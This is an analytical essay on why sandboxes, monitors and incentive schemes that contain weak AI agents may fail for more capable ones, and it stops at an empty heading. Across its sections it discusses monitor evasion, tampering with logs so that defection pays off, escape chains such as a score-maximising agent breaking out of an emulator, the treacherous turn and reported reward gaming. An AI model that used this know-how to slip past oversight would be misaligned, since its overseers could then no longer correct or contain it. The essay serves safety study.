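# Why capable AI systems can undo the environmental guarantees that make weaker systems safe

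## What an environmental guarantee is and why it can be enough for a weak system

An environmental guarantee is a reason, based on an AI system's surroundings rather than its aims or habits, to expect the system to behave safely. For example, the system may have no network connection, or it may have one but lack the skill to misuse it. Engineers have long relied on such guarantees to run programs they do not fully trust. Many people who work on AI safety think they hold only up to some level of ability, because a capable enough system can model, exploit or change the surroundings its operators rely on.

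An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Suppose a coding agent is told to make some failing tests pass in a software project. It runs in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Like most software, the project depends on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. The agent can't build the project without them, so the sandbox has one outside connection, to a service that supplies packages.

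Plenty of real agents work under roughly these conditions. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, the guide to the hosted machines on which the company's coding agent runs, every session gets a fresh virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and a new environment starts with network access limited to package suppliers and other listed sites. For its tests of hacking ability, OpenAI (2026) went further and allowed its models nothing but package installs, through a go-between server that the company ran itself. (The models got out anyway, as the company disclosed in July.)

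Suppose the operator wants to be sure that the agent will not send the project's source code to a stranger. One reason for confidence would be the agent's disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way that it carries from one setting to another. If training has given it a settled reluctance to leak other people's code, it will be as reluctant on an open network as in the sandbox. Another reason is that the agent has nowhere to send the code from inside the sandbox. This is an environmental guarantee, and it no longer holds once the agent is outside the sandbox.

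Most such guarantees come from containment, which uses software, hardware, physical separation or rules for the people around a system to limit what it can reach or affect. A sandbox is one form of containment. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), an account of how the company uses its own coding agent, describes the sandbox as the technical boundary that sets where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which files stay protected. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. This setup fits a comparison the philosopher Carlsmith makes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* to a prison, where the bars are static but the guards notice things and respond. OpenAI has given part of the guarding to a second AI agent, which can approve low-risk requests on its own.

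None of this requires a malicious agent. The coding agent optimizes, meaning that it searches possible actions for those that score best on an objective, which here is passing tests. If copying the answer from a place it isn't supposed to access scores as well as fixing the bug, the score doesn't rule out copying. The environment therefore has to withstand a search, which is harder than withstanding accidents.

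### Three grounds

The source code might stay in the sandbox for one of three reasons. A leak may be impossible there, the agent may be unable to find or execute a way to leak the code, or the agent may be able to leak it but refrain because it would not gain by doing so. We call these reasons impossibility, inability and unprofitability.

Anthropic's guide describes a way to make it impossible for an agent to read a secret key from its own machine, however clever the agent is. A user can let the agent call an outside service that requires the key, and a proxy adds the key to each request after the request has left the virtual machine, so the key is never on the machine. This guarantee covers only the machine itself, and it assumes that the proxy works and that the outside service does not send the key back.

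The safety of the package connection is less clear. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the equivalent guide for Codex, states that internet access is off by default after set-up, but that a user who turns it on can choose a preset list of sites for common software dependencies. The list has about seventy domains, including google.com, github.com and microsoft.com, and OpenAI recommends allowing only what the job needs. On Anthropic's machines, some kinds of traffic bypass the list of permitted sites. An engineer could not confidently say that no possible use of such an arrangement does harm, but can reasonably believe that a particular agent is unable to find a harmful one, so the guarantee rests on the agent's inability.

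Unprofitability works by changing the AI's incentives. According to Carlsmith, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option, so an operator can make the rogue option less likely to succeed or make good behaviour more rewarding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in a chapter summary by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. In the example, an AI's final goal is to receive certain secret strings of numbers, called "reward tokens". Its designers arrange its preferences so that the first token brings 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second brings 99% of what remains, and so on. They also ensure the AI always believes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk.

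If the maximum is 1, defection is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.9702, from the next token, plus 0.01 if every later token arrives, for a total of 0.9802. Cooperation is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, from the next token, plus 0.0098 if the same odds apply to the token after that, for a total of 0.9899. Cooperation is worth more because the AI has almost nothing left to gain in the long run.

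The example depends entirely on the 2%, and keeping a risk of detection at the intended level is harder than it sounds. In *Option control*, an earlier version of his essay, Carlsmith calculates that if an AI needs five bad actions to escape and its overseers check one action in a thousand, the chance that all five go unchecked is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%.

### The same thing in symbols

The notation below is a reconstruction that none of these writers uses. It follows Carlsmith's remark that an AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment.

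Let $A(E)$ be the set of all actions possible in environment $E$, where an "action" may be a long sequence of steps. Let $c$ stand for a system's capability, and let $F(c,E)$ be its reachable actions: those it can both find and carry out. $F(c,E)$ always lies inside $A(E)$. Let $H$ be the harmful actions, the ones the operator wants to exclude. The guarantee is then

$$F(c,E) \cap H = \varnothing,$$

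or in words, nothing the system can reach is harmful.

Impossibility is the condition $A(E) \cap H = \varnothing$, meaning that the environment permits no harmful action. No subset of the permitted actions can then contain a harmful one, so the guarantee holds for every value of $c$.

In the remaining case, inability, $A(E)$ contains harmful actions but $F(c,E)$ does not. The guarantee still holds, but it depends on $c$.

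Unprofitability fits the guarantee less well because the system *can* reach something harmful. The guarantee as written is therefore false, and the operator has to rely on a weaker claim about what the system will choose. Let $V(a)$ be the value the system expects from action $a$, judged by its own objective, and let $b$ be its best harmless action. The weaker claim requires $V(h) < V(b)$ for every harmful action $h$ in $H$.

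Capability, $c$, appears explicitly only in the condition for inability. The claims that a system has no way out or nothing to gain don't mention it, but critics of environmental guarantees start by doubting that this means they will hold for the next model. $V$ depends on the odds of success, which depend on skill. And a sandbox that nobody has yet broken looks the same from outside whether its harmful actions are absent or merely undiscovered.

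### Why this is good enough for weak systems

For ordinary software the doubt hardly matters. A payroll program does what its code prescribes and doesn't search for anything else to do. It has bugs, but a bug could do serious damage from inside a decent sandbox only if it hit a flaw in the sandbox by chance and then, also by chance, took the right steps to exploit it. $F(c,E)$ is therefore small, and it doesn't change over time.

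A weak agent does search for ways out, which makes the guarantee somewhat less reassuring, but it searches where its operators have already looked. If it can only think of escapes that a competent engineer would also think of, the engineer can close them beforehand, and its clumsier attempts will show up in the logs. Carlsmith sees the core difficulty in restricting an AI's options as superhuman strategies, which people could not have come up with themselves or cannot recognise while they are under way. He writes that this form of the problem goes away if people can at least detect every strategy within the system's range. He also warns that real systems will have uneven abilities, so an agent that is mediocre in general may still outdo people at some particular thing. For a sandbox to be enough, the agent therefore has to be weak at the specific skills needed to defeat it.

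With an environmental guarantee, nobody needs to know the system's motivations. This helps a great deal, because the inner workings of present AI models are hard to read and good behaviour under observation can have more than one explanation. *Option control* describes the limiting case: if an AI has no option with any real chance of leading to a takeover, then controlling its motivations "becomes irrelevant" to preventing one. One well-built sandbox also works for any number of models of similar ability, from any developer, without a fresh study of each one's character.

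People also rely on their surroundings when dealing with each other. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports the economist Robin Hanson's view that you trust your neighbours because the same institutions keep the peace among all of you, not because you are confident that they share your values. Hanson would like AIs brought under the same institutions. In the terms used here, these institutions provide safety mostly through unprofitability, since your neighbour could rob you but it would go badly for him.

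Even with a weak agent, a guarantee excludes only the actions somebody has put into $H$. The sandboxed coding agent can still write a bad repair that passes the tests, and its user can still ship it. Unlike the other grounds for a guarantee, unprofitability also requires the operator to have some idea of what the system values, since otherwise the operator cannot tell which actions would be unprofitable for it. Bostrom avoids this problem by stipulating that the system craves tokens. *Option control* suggests offering goods that are useful for almost any goal, such as computing power, which reduces but does not remove the need to know an AI's aims.

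### Where the ideas come from

Work on this in computing goes back more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program might do its job badly, which the customer could see from the wrong answers, or it might pass the data to the program's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called the problem of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

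Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as writing to a file that the program's owner can read. The program could also encode data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it loads the machine so that another program monitoring performance picks up a signal. Any measurable effect lets some information through, though perhaps very slowly. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program is enough to stop all of these leaks, but Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. Full isolation is also impractical for the coding agent, which is why its sandbox includes a package service.

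So Lampson relaxed the rule. A confined program may call other programs if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them, and the customer has to trust the supervisor (the core of the operating system). The supervisor's designers must then list every channel through which information could leave and block each one. Lampson argued that this was possible but admitted that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A customer who can tolerate some leakage has the easier option of capping its rate.

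Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program." This is the same distinction as the one between a guarantee and a disposition. He wanted to be able to confine an *arbitrary* program, which means making leaks impossible without assuming anything about what the program is like. In 1973, the human owner had to think of the leak before the program ran, but an agent can now look for leaks itself while it runs.

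Bostrom brought the distinction into the study of advanced AI. His 2014 book divides control methods into capability control and motivation selection. An EA Forum entry explains that the first restricts what an AI can do and the second restricts what it wants to do. Capability control has four main types. Boxing isolates the system physically or limits the flow of information, in the extreme case to a text terminal that gives only yes-or-no answers. Incentive methods, such as the token scheme, arrange the environment so that cooperation serves the AI's own goals. Stunting handicaps the system, for example with slow hardware or restricted data. Tripwires are tests and detectors that shut the project down when the system tries to break out, shows unexpected abilities or changes internally in suspicious ways.

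These methods match the three grounds only roughly. Boxing is meant to provide impossibility, though in practice it often provides inability. Stunting lowers $c$ directly, so it changes the system rather than its surroundings. Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, because too much leaves just another dumb piece of software and too little lets the AI overcome its handicaps. Incentive methods don't fit neatly into his scheme, just as unprofitability doesn't fit neatly into the notation above. The summary at IEET calls their placement slightly confusing because they seem to overlap with motivation selection. Bostrom was firm that either family of methods has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, since it may be impossible to constrain the system afterwards.

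## The argument that growing capability undoes such guarantees

Critics of environmental guarantees argue that a sandbox that contains a weaker system can fail to contain a more capable one. In the notation above, they hold that a guarantee based on inability or unprofitability fails once $c$ is high enough. They also suspect that most of what operators call impossibility is really inability.

According to this argument, a more capable system can get past its limits in three ways. It can learn what the guarantee depends on, search until it finds a rare failure, or change its environment so that something impossible becomes possible or a penalty stops mattering. Even if the system does none of this, its owners may loosen the limits because a freer system is more useful. Whether a system would have any reason to break out is a separate dispute.

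### Robustness to scale

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018), whose framing alignment researchers still use, argues that a proposal for building an AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capabilities change. A proposal is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on limits to the AI's power. One way to check is to imagine that the AI maximized whatever it optimizes for, and ask whether the result would be acceptable.

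One of Garrabrant's examples of failure closely resembles a sandboxed agent. A designer gives an AI an incentive to do one thing, then adds restrictions so that the best way of doing it has a side effect the designer likes. When the AI scales up, it finds a way around the restrictions. For the coding agent, the incentive is to pass the tests, and the side effect is a program that works. Only the restrictions against editing the tests or fetching a finished answer tie passing the tests to writing a working program. An agent that gets around them still passes, even though its program may not work.

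Garrabrant also asks for robustness to relative scale, meaning that safety shouldn't depend on the parts of a system being about equally powerful. If one part suggests plans, another looks for faults in them, and only the first improves, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. This problem could also arise when one AI approves another's requests, as in OpenAI's set-up for its coding agent. One commenter, adamShimi, doubted that this kind of robustness was as fundamental as the others, since parts that go through the same training will often be about equally strong. That reasoning doesn't apply when an operator picks an older, weaker model as the checker because it seems more trustworthy.

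Garrabrant says the post is meant "to communicate, not to persuade", and he accepts that people may have to depend on systems that are not very robust and take care not to push them too far. He worries that large jumps in capability could come quickly if AI is still early on its growth curve. That matters because an operator can manage with a temporary guarantee only if they can foresee when it will fail.

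In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a stricter test, which asks whether an AI's code would do harm if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would, Yudkowsky would treat that as a bug now, however unlikely the scenario, just as NASA would fix code that crashed during a rare alignment of planets. He argues that guesses about what an advanced agent can't find out or do should not be "load-bearing". No environmental guarantee could pass this test, because nothing in its surroundings limits an omnipotent system, so the test doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular sandbox is good enough for a particular model. Yudkowsky would still put the hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence behind building an agent that doesn't want to communicate in secret.

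### Learning what the guarantee depends on

A weak agent in a sandbox may learn only that some commands work and others return errors, while a more capable agent can work out which component refused a command, what that component checks and what assumptions those checks rely on. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) applies this reasoning to a simple safety measure, the off switch. Some commentators had been reassured that people can interrupt any present program, if necessary by cutting the power. The paper responds that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability) could understand that it has an off switch and devise ways around it.

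Their requirements for a container show how much they think such knowledge matters. An AGI should be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail, and the ban on inspection makes sense only if knowing about a tripwire helps an AGI avoid it. They would also limit an AGI's contact with people according to its intelligence. Past some level, an untrusted AGI should not hold two-way conversations, and at a higher level its operators should handle even its log files with great care.

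Weak agents are manageable partly because engineers can anticipate the ways they could escape. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes when this stops working. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their own minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard, although the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people don't. Someone in the 11th century would understand cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't see why an air conditioner should work, even if shown a sketch of one. An operator in that position can't list the escape routes in advance, and might not recognise an escape plan even after seeing it.

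Tic-tac-toe is one exception. The game is so small that a person who knows the basic strategies can always draw, however clever the opponent. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only while the opponent can do nothing except play, and that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated real world.

### Searching for rare failures

Suppose that one action sequence in a million breaks a guarantee. If a system tries sequences at random, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries works is

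$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n.$$

For 1,000 tries this is 0.1%. For a million tries it is 63%.

A system that knows more can need fewer tries to break a guarantee. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring a search by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The reciprocal of that share, written as a power of two, has an exponent equal to the number of bits of optimization. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits. If one sequence in a million breaks the guarantee, 1,000 tries have a 0.1% chance of finding one. Ten bits of prior knowledge are equivalent to ten correct yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining sequences but none that work. They narrow the search 1,024-fold, so about one remaining sequence in 977 breaks the guarantee, and the same 1,000 tries have a 64%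 chance of success.

This arithmetic illustrates the argument but can't estimate the risk from a real sandbox. Commenters complained early on that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the number of trials, and *How to measure optimisation power* questions what "a million random tries" means. The answer depends on how one counts sequences, so nobody can get a figure like "one in a million" by inspecting a sandbox. Real attempts also aren't independent, since the system often learns from a failed one. Despite these problems, if the share of harmful sequences is exactly zero, the chance of harm stays at zero for every $n$, and extra knowledge doesn't raise it.

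The standard objection to closing each hole as it turns up is Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. If a search settles on action $X$ and the operator forbids $X$, the next-best action will often be something very similar that the ban doesn't cover. In the entry's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it starts planning to give them heroin. After they penalise that, the AI becomes a little smarter and turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on any list, and later to paying people to administer the heroin. After each patch it behaves well again until its options widen. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the replacements stay so close because the banned behaviour probably scored very well, and its close neighbours therefore do too.

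According to Arbital, the problem arises when the AI is searching, when the domain is too rich for people to describe every relevant neighbour of $X$, and when nobody can specify exactly what they value. A ban on the centre square in tic-tac-toe holds because one can check all the other squares. For richer domains, the entry recommends approving a narrow set of actions rather than forbidding bad ones. The coding agent's list of permitted websites already follows this advice, but a list that includes github.com permits everything that can be done through that site, and no one has checked all of those actions.

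Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, broadly agreed in the comments but drew a different lesson. He thought a system that maximizes an explicit goal, limited only by the bans its designers thought to include, was "totally doomed" for many reasons, and he expected reasonable people to build something else. His reply answers the objection as it applies to an AI's goals, but it works less well for sandboxes, because companies do run agents on scored tasks with restricted permissions.

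### Searches that understood nothing

Guarantees can be broken without intelligence, as some of the best-documented cases show. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, and fills the next generation with altered copies of those that did best. It has no model of anything, yet it regularly breaks assumptions its users didn't know they were making.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution on a real chip that software could rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought this couldn't work, because the tones were about 100,000 times slower than the cells. Thompson ran 50 candidates per generation for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, and got a circuit that did the task perfectly.

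When he traced how it worked, he found that only 32 cells mattered, and that some of those had no wired path to the output. Holding these unconnected cells at a constant value still made the circuit worse. They were probably acting through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. Chip designers would treat such cells as isolated, a simplification that makes chips possible to design, but nothing in the search required the circuit to conform to it.

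The circuit was also fragile. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7%, and the search took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. The circuit worked over the 10°C temperature range it was exposed to during the experiment, but not much beyond it.

A few years later, Layzell tried to evolve oscillators (circuits that generate a regular signal) from ten transistors, an experiment he and Bird describe in *The Evolved Radio*. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but scored well by acting as radios, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from nearby PCs. In other experiments, a circuit stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring it, and some oscillators failed when a soldering iron on a nearby bench lost mains power. Bird and Layzell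 concluded that this kind of search can potentially exploit any physical characteristic that influences the circuit. Babcock and colleagues worry about radio signals travelling the other way, noting that an AGI on a computer with no network connection could in principle signal to the outside by adjusting its computations to vary the machine's radio emissions.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects more examples from software, told first-hand by researchers. One program-repair tool scored candidates by comparing their output with target files. A candidate deleted the files, and the faulty scoring code then gave it and all its rivals full marks. When a different project capped processor use, the tool produced programs that slept forever. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tested each mutant digital organism in an isolated environment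 and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing there. When he made the test inputs resemble normal ones, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

These anecdotes were selected as the best of 90 submissions, so they don't show how often such things happen. In some of them, patching worked. Ofria's final fix, which tracked reproduction along each line of descent, succeeded, as did the patches to the program-repair tool. But a group of physicists patched their energy model after the search put every carbon atom in the same place, got another physically impossible answer, and gave up on the collaboration. Patches can eventually work when the searcher stays the same, which is consistent with the nearest-unblocked argument,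 in which the trouble returns only when the AI improves.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek. These agents learned by trial and error instead of evolving, but they needed enormous experience too. Teams of hiders and seekers earned points only for staying out of sight or keeping opponents in view, not for touching the boxes and ramps around them. After about 25 million games the hiders were building forts out of boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get in. The hiders soon learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

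The researchers believed this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and "surf" it to the fort. The physics simulation let agents move themselves even when they were not standing on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could grip it and take it along. OpenAI said it had not known that the environment supported some of the strategies. The hiders responded by locking every box before the seekers could use it. Baker and colleagues described the space of strategies as bounded and doubted that it held any beyond these six stages.

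These cases make it harder to define a capability threshold, the level of ability above which a guarantee is no longer reliable, in terms of intelligence. The default hide-and-seek network had only 1.6 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and Thompson's search didn't use a network at all, but both made a great many attempts. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a system less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching where they have trouble looking. The reachable actions in $F(c,E)$ therefore depend on how many attempts the system gets and how quickly it gets feedback, as well as on its intelligence.

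Blind search is less threatening to a real sandbox, however, because it needs partial credit. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he scored only whether the output was above or below a fixed voltage, and he stressed the need for a path of very small improvements. Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get his search started. A security boundary usually gives no partial credit, because a nearly correct password fails like any other wrong one. To get past such a boundary, a system has to understand something about what lies on the other side, so greater intelligence does matter here.

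### Layers and detection

A series of barriers can accidentally supply the partial credit. Babcock and colleagues recommend "defense in depth", which uses overlapping layers of safeguards, with the outer layers exposed to attack only after the inner ones have failed. Suppose there are three layers and each try at a layer has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through. A try that had to defeat all three at once would succeed one time in a million. But an agent that gets through one layer can usually stay through it while it works on the next, so it needs an average of 100 tries per layer, or about 300 in total.

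Operators have some control over whether progress lasts. Babcock and colleagues want containers to restore the hardware to a pristine state after each test and to keep an AGI from storing information between tests. Anthropic supplies a fresh virtual machine for each coding session, which also discards progress. If every try started from a clean machine, the odds would return to one in a million. But a model can make many tries in a single session, and a model that already knows how the first layer fails loses very little when the machine resets.

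The figure of 300 also assumes that failed tries cost the agent nothing, and this is probably its least realistic feature. Babcock and colleagues would combine the layers with intrusion detection, so that developers notice an attempt and shut the AGI down before it can build on its progress. Let $s$ be the chance that a try defeats the current layer, and let $d$ be the share of failed tries that monitors catch, with each catch ending the attempt. A try succeeds with probability $s$, gets caught with probability $(1-s)d$, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. The chance that it gets through the layer before it gets caught is

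$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)d}.$$

If $s$ and $d$ are both 1%, the chance of getting through one layer is just over 50%, and the chance of getting through three is the cube of that, about 13%. If monitors catch 10% of failures ($d$ = 10%), the chance falls to about 9% per layer and less than 0.1% for all three.

| Share of failed tries caught | Chance of passing three layers, 1 try in 100 works | Chance of passing three layers, 1 try in 10 works |
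|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 13% | 77% |
| 10% | 0.08% | 15% |
| All | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

This is a good reply to the argument from search. Even a monitor that misses nine failures out of ten turns near-certain eventual escape into a remote chance, and the operator doesn't have to prove that anything is impossible. When monitors catch every failure, the odds return to exactly one in a million, the same as if all the layers had to fail at once.

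The right-hand column shows the critics' answer. Being ten times as good at each layer raises an agent's chance of success from 0.08% to 15% against the same monitors. That chance depends roughly on the ratio of $s$ to $d$, and modelling can change both, since an agent that knows what the monitors check can arrange to fail where they don't check. Layers can also share a weakness. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AGI might gain higher-level control directly through its outputs and bypass some layers, which reduces the "effective depth" of the design.

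Running many copies also raises the risk. If 1,000 copies each make an independent attempt with the same 0.08% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54%. Nearly all the others would set off an alarm, however, so this is mainly a danger if the operator shuts down only the copy that was caught.

### Changing the environment

The calculations above assume a fixed environment, but the more radical part of the argument is that a capable system can change it. Suppose the operator has checked that $A(E)$ contains nothing harmful, but one of the permitted actions turns $E$ into a different environment, $E'$. Safety then depends on $A(E')$, which nobody has checked. In the coding example, the agent may be unable to send the source code to a stranger until it edits a settings file that somebody left writable.

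Since an "action" here can be a long sequence of steps, the sequence that edits the file and then sends the code was in $A(E)$ from the start. The operator's claim of impossibility was false because it described the boundary and left out the ways to alter it. Reshaping can't defeat a true impossibility, because the first alteration has to be something that the environment permits and the system can find. But a claim of impossibility has to cover everything the system could do to the machine, the network and the monitors, which makes it a much larger claim than "there is no network connection".

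Babcock and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary AGI whose only objective is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. It begins by running and jumping. To score higher, it explores all of the game's mechanics, including those people call bugs, which would be as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and to run their own code inside the game. Running code makes it possible to reach the highest score the game can store, $2^{31}-1$, or a little over two billion.

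The AGI might be satisfied with that. But some test environments copy the score into a field that can hold larger numbers before the AI sees it, so a still higher score is possible. The AGI therefore looks for weaknesses in the software simulating the games console and escapes onto the host computer. It has now broken out of a restricted environment twice, and each time its score has risen by many orders of magnitude. From the host computer it might discover the internet, and other games of Mario with low scores it could raise. The paper says that what follows could be harmless or "quite problematic".

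The AGI's objective never changes in this story, and the AGI needs neither hostility nor a plan. It takes each step outward because doing so earns points. The story's weakness is that it assumes the AGI is able to take these steps. In 2016 no system could do any of this, and the authors thought it might be many decades before an AGI was smart enough to be concerning. Ten years later, agents were getting out of test environments at leading AI companies.

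The paper also lists subgoals that many, but not all, AGIs under test would probably share. A system that knows it has goals would want systems like itself to continue existing. One that knows it is under test would want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested, and would want to control the test environment to gain information and leverage. If it guessed that there was a world outside, it would want to gain influence there, for example by copying itself to other computers. It would also look for security flaws that would help. This creates a problem for developers, because "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." The list comes from reasoning about goals in general, not from observing any AI, so it depends on the assumption that the system pursues goals in that sense.

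An AI that can reshape its environment may also be able to make defection profitable. In Bostrom's reward-token scheme, cooperation is worth at least 0.9899, and defection at a risk $r$ of losing the next token is worth at most $0.99(1-r)+0.01$. The two are equal when $r$ is about 1.02%. An AI that could halve the intended 2% risk to 1%, say by tampering with a log that its overseers rely on, would no longer have a guaranteed reason to cooperate, even though the penalty itself would be unchanged. This is presumably one reason Babcock and colleagues insist that an AGI must have no direct control over its own logs and debugging information. An AI that gained control of the token supply would risk even less by defecting.

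### Owners who loosen the limits

An environment can also become more permissive without the system doing anything. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes several sources of risk that people often conflate. More capable AIs may be more likely to develop seriously bad aims without anyone noticing, and they are better at sabotage and at escaping control. People will also use them more and let them act on more things. Weak AIs stay out of high-stakes work mainly because they aren't good enough at it to be worth using, and people check their output where mistakes would be serious. Once AIs are good enough, companies will probably run them autonomously on a massive scale because it is so productive.

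In the notation, $E$ depends on $c$, so the operator should be asking about $F(c,E(c))$. A sound test of next year's model in this year's sandbox can therefore miss important risks if the model will be deployed with production passwords that nobody would have given its predecessor. The guarantee can also fail this way without superhuman strategies, because an ordinary mistake can do more damage when the agent making it has more access.

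The burden that containment places on developers also weakens these guarantees. Babcock and colleagues called containment "light" if it took developers about as much effort as using a software library, "medium" if it noticeably slowed the work, and "heavy" if it severely limited the AI's usefulness. Restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers would keep it from persuading people to release it, but would count as heavy containment. They doubted that researchers in 2016 would adopt anything beyond light measures. They also noted that developers sometimes add unintended connections to an isolated machine to get around a technical problem.

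There is some evidence of this loosening in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among the longest sessions, the time the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports from the same research that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. It also cites a 93% approval rate for the requests that users do see, so the remaining checks rarely stop anything. Agents are also working in more places. Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and the following spring.

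These figures support the claim that owners loosen limits, but only partly support the claim that they do so because models improve. Session length rose smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic took to mean that greater capability wasn't the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Owners can apparently loosen limits even when the model hasn't changed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have partly replaced approving actions in advance with supervising the agent as it works. That can work well for mistakes that unfold slowly enough for someone to notice.

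Redwood Research roughly estimates the combined effect of better skills, worse aims and wider access at a company that makes no special effort against non-obvious misalignment. AIs that triple the speed of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The estimate rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AIs just able to automate the research completely. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, and they don't show how much of the increase comes from access alone. Owners have more control over access than over skills or aims, but they usually extend it because the agent has behaved well so far. Anthropic calls this a "steady accumulation of trust", and users built up much of that trust while they were still approving each step.

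## Why safe behaviour under containment is weak evidence about a stronger system

Owners who give an agent more access because it has behaved well so far are treating its record as evidence of its disposition. John Danaher describes the reasoning behind this in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, where it is also the obvious reply to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. Developers could keep an AI in a box that simulates the real world, test it there many times, and release it once it seems to pose no danger. Danaher calls this the "safety test objection". He doesn't fully endorse it, but he thinks rejecting it may have serious drawbacks.

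In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to drawing from a barrel. Many random draws from barrel A can put statistical limits on what the next draw from A will be, but they give no such guarantee about barrel B. They may still be informative about B if the barrels are alike. For example, nobody thinks the mass of an electron will change on New Year's Day, although logic alone can't exclude it. The dispute is therefore about whether there are specific reasons to expect an AI to behave differently once it has more ability or freedom than it had under test.

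Suppose the coding agent completes 1,000 runs in its sandbox without a harmful action. If each run has a chance $p$ of harm, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Even in the same sandbox, a rate just under 0.3% would still produce nearly 3,000 harmful runs in a million. The bound also holds only if later runs resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't apply to next year's model, or to this one if it is given a production password.

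### How the barrels can differ

*Context disaster* gives two main reasons to expect a stronger system to behave differently. In the first, "more options, more problems", the AI's goal stays the same but the best way to achieve it changes. The happiness-seeking AI that turned to giving people heroin would be an example, if at first it could please people only by doing its tasks well. At that stage it wouldn't have needed to hide anything, and the programmers would have been right about how it behaved.

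The second is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the AI realises that its goal differs from what the programmers intended and that they will edit the goal if they notice. So it behaves as they would like until they can no longer stop it.

Yudkowsky describes both with one comparison. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans the AI can come up with and carry out during testing, and $\Pi_2$ the wider set it has later. In the notation above, these are $F(c,E)$ before and after $c$ rises or $E$ opens up. From each set, the AI picks the plan it expects to serve its own goal best. We score the plans by human values, with zero for never having run the AI. In both cases, the programmers expect the first plan to turn out well, and the AI expects the later plan to turn out badly by human standards. The cases differ in what the AI expects from its first plan.

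| | Programmers' forecast for the plan chosen in testing | AI's forecast for the same plan | AI's forecast for the plan chosen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More options, more problems | Good | Good | Bad |
| Treacherous turn | Good | Bad | Bad |

The two cases call for different evidence. In the first case, a perfect lie detector would find nothing because the AI has no secret, but a test that offered it the wider options might expose the problem. In the second case, even that test could fail if the AI recognised it as a test.

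### What a clean record does to suspicion

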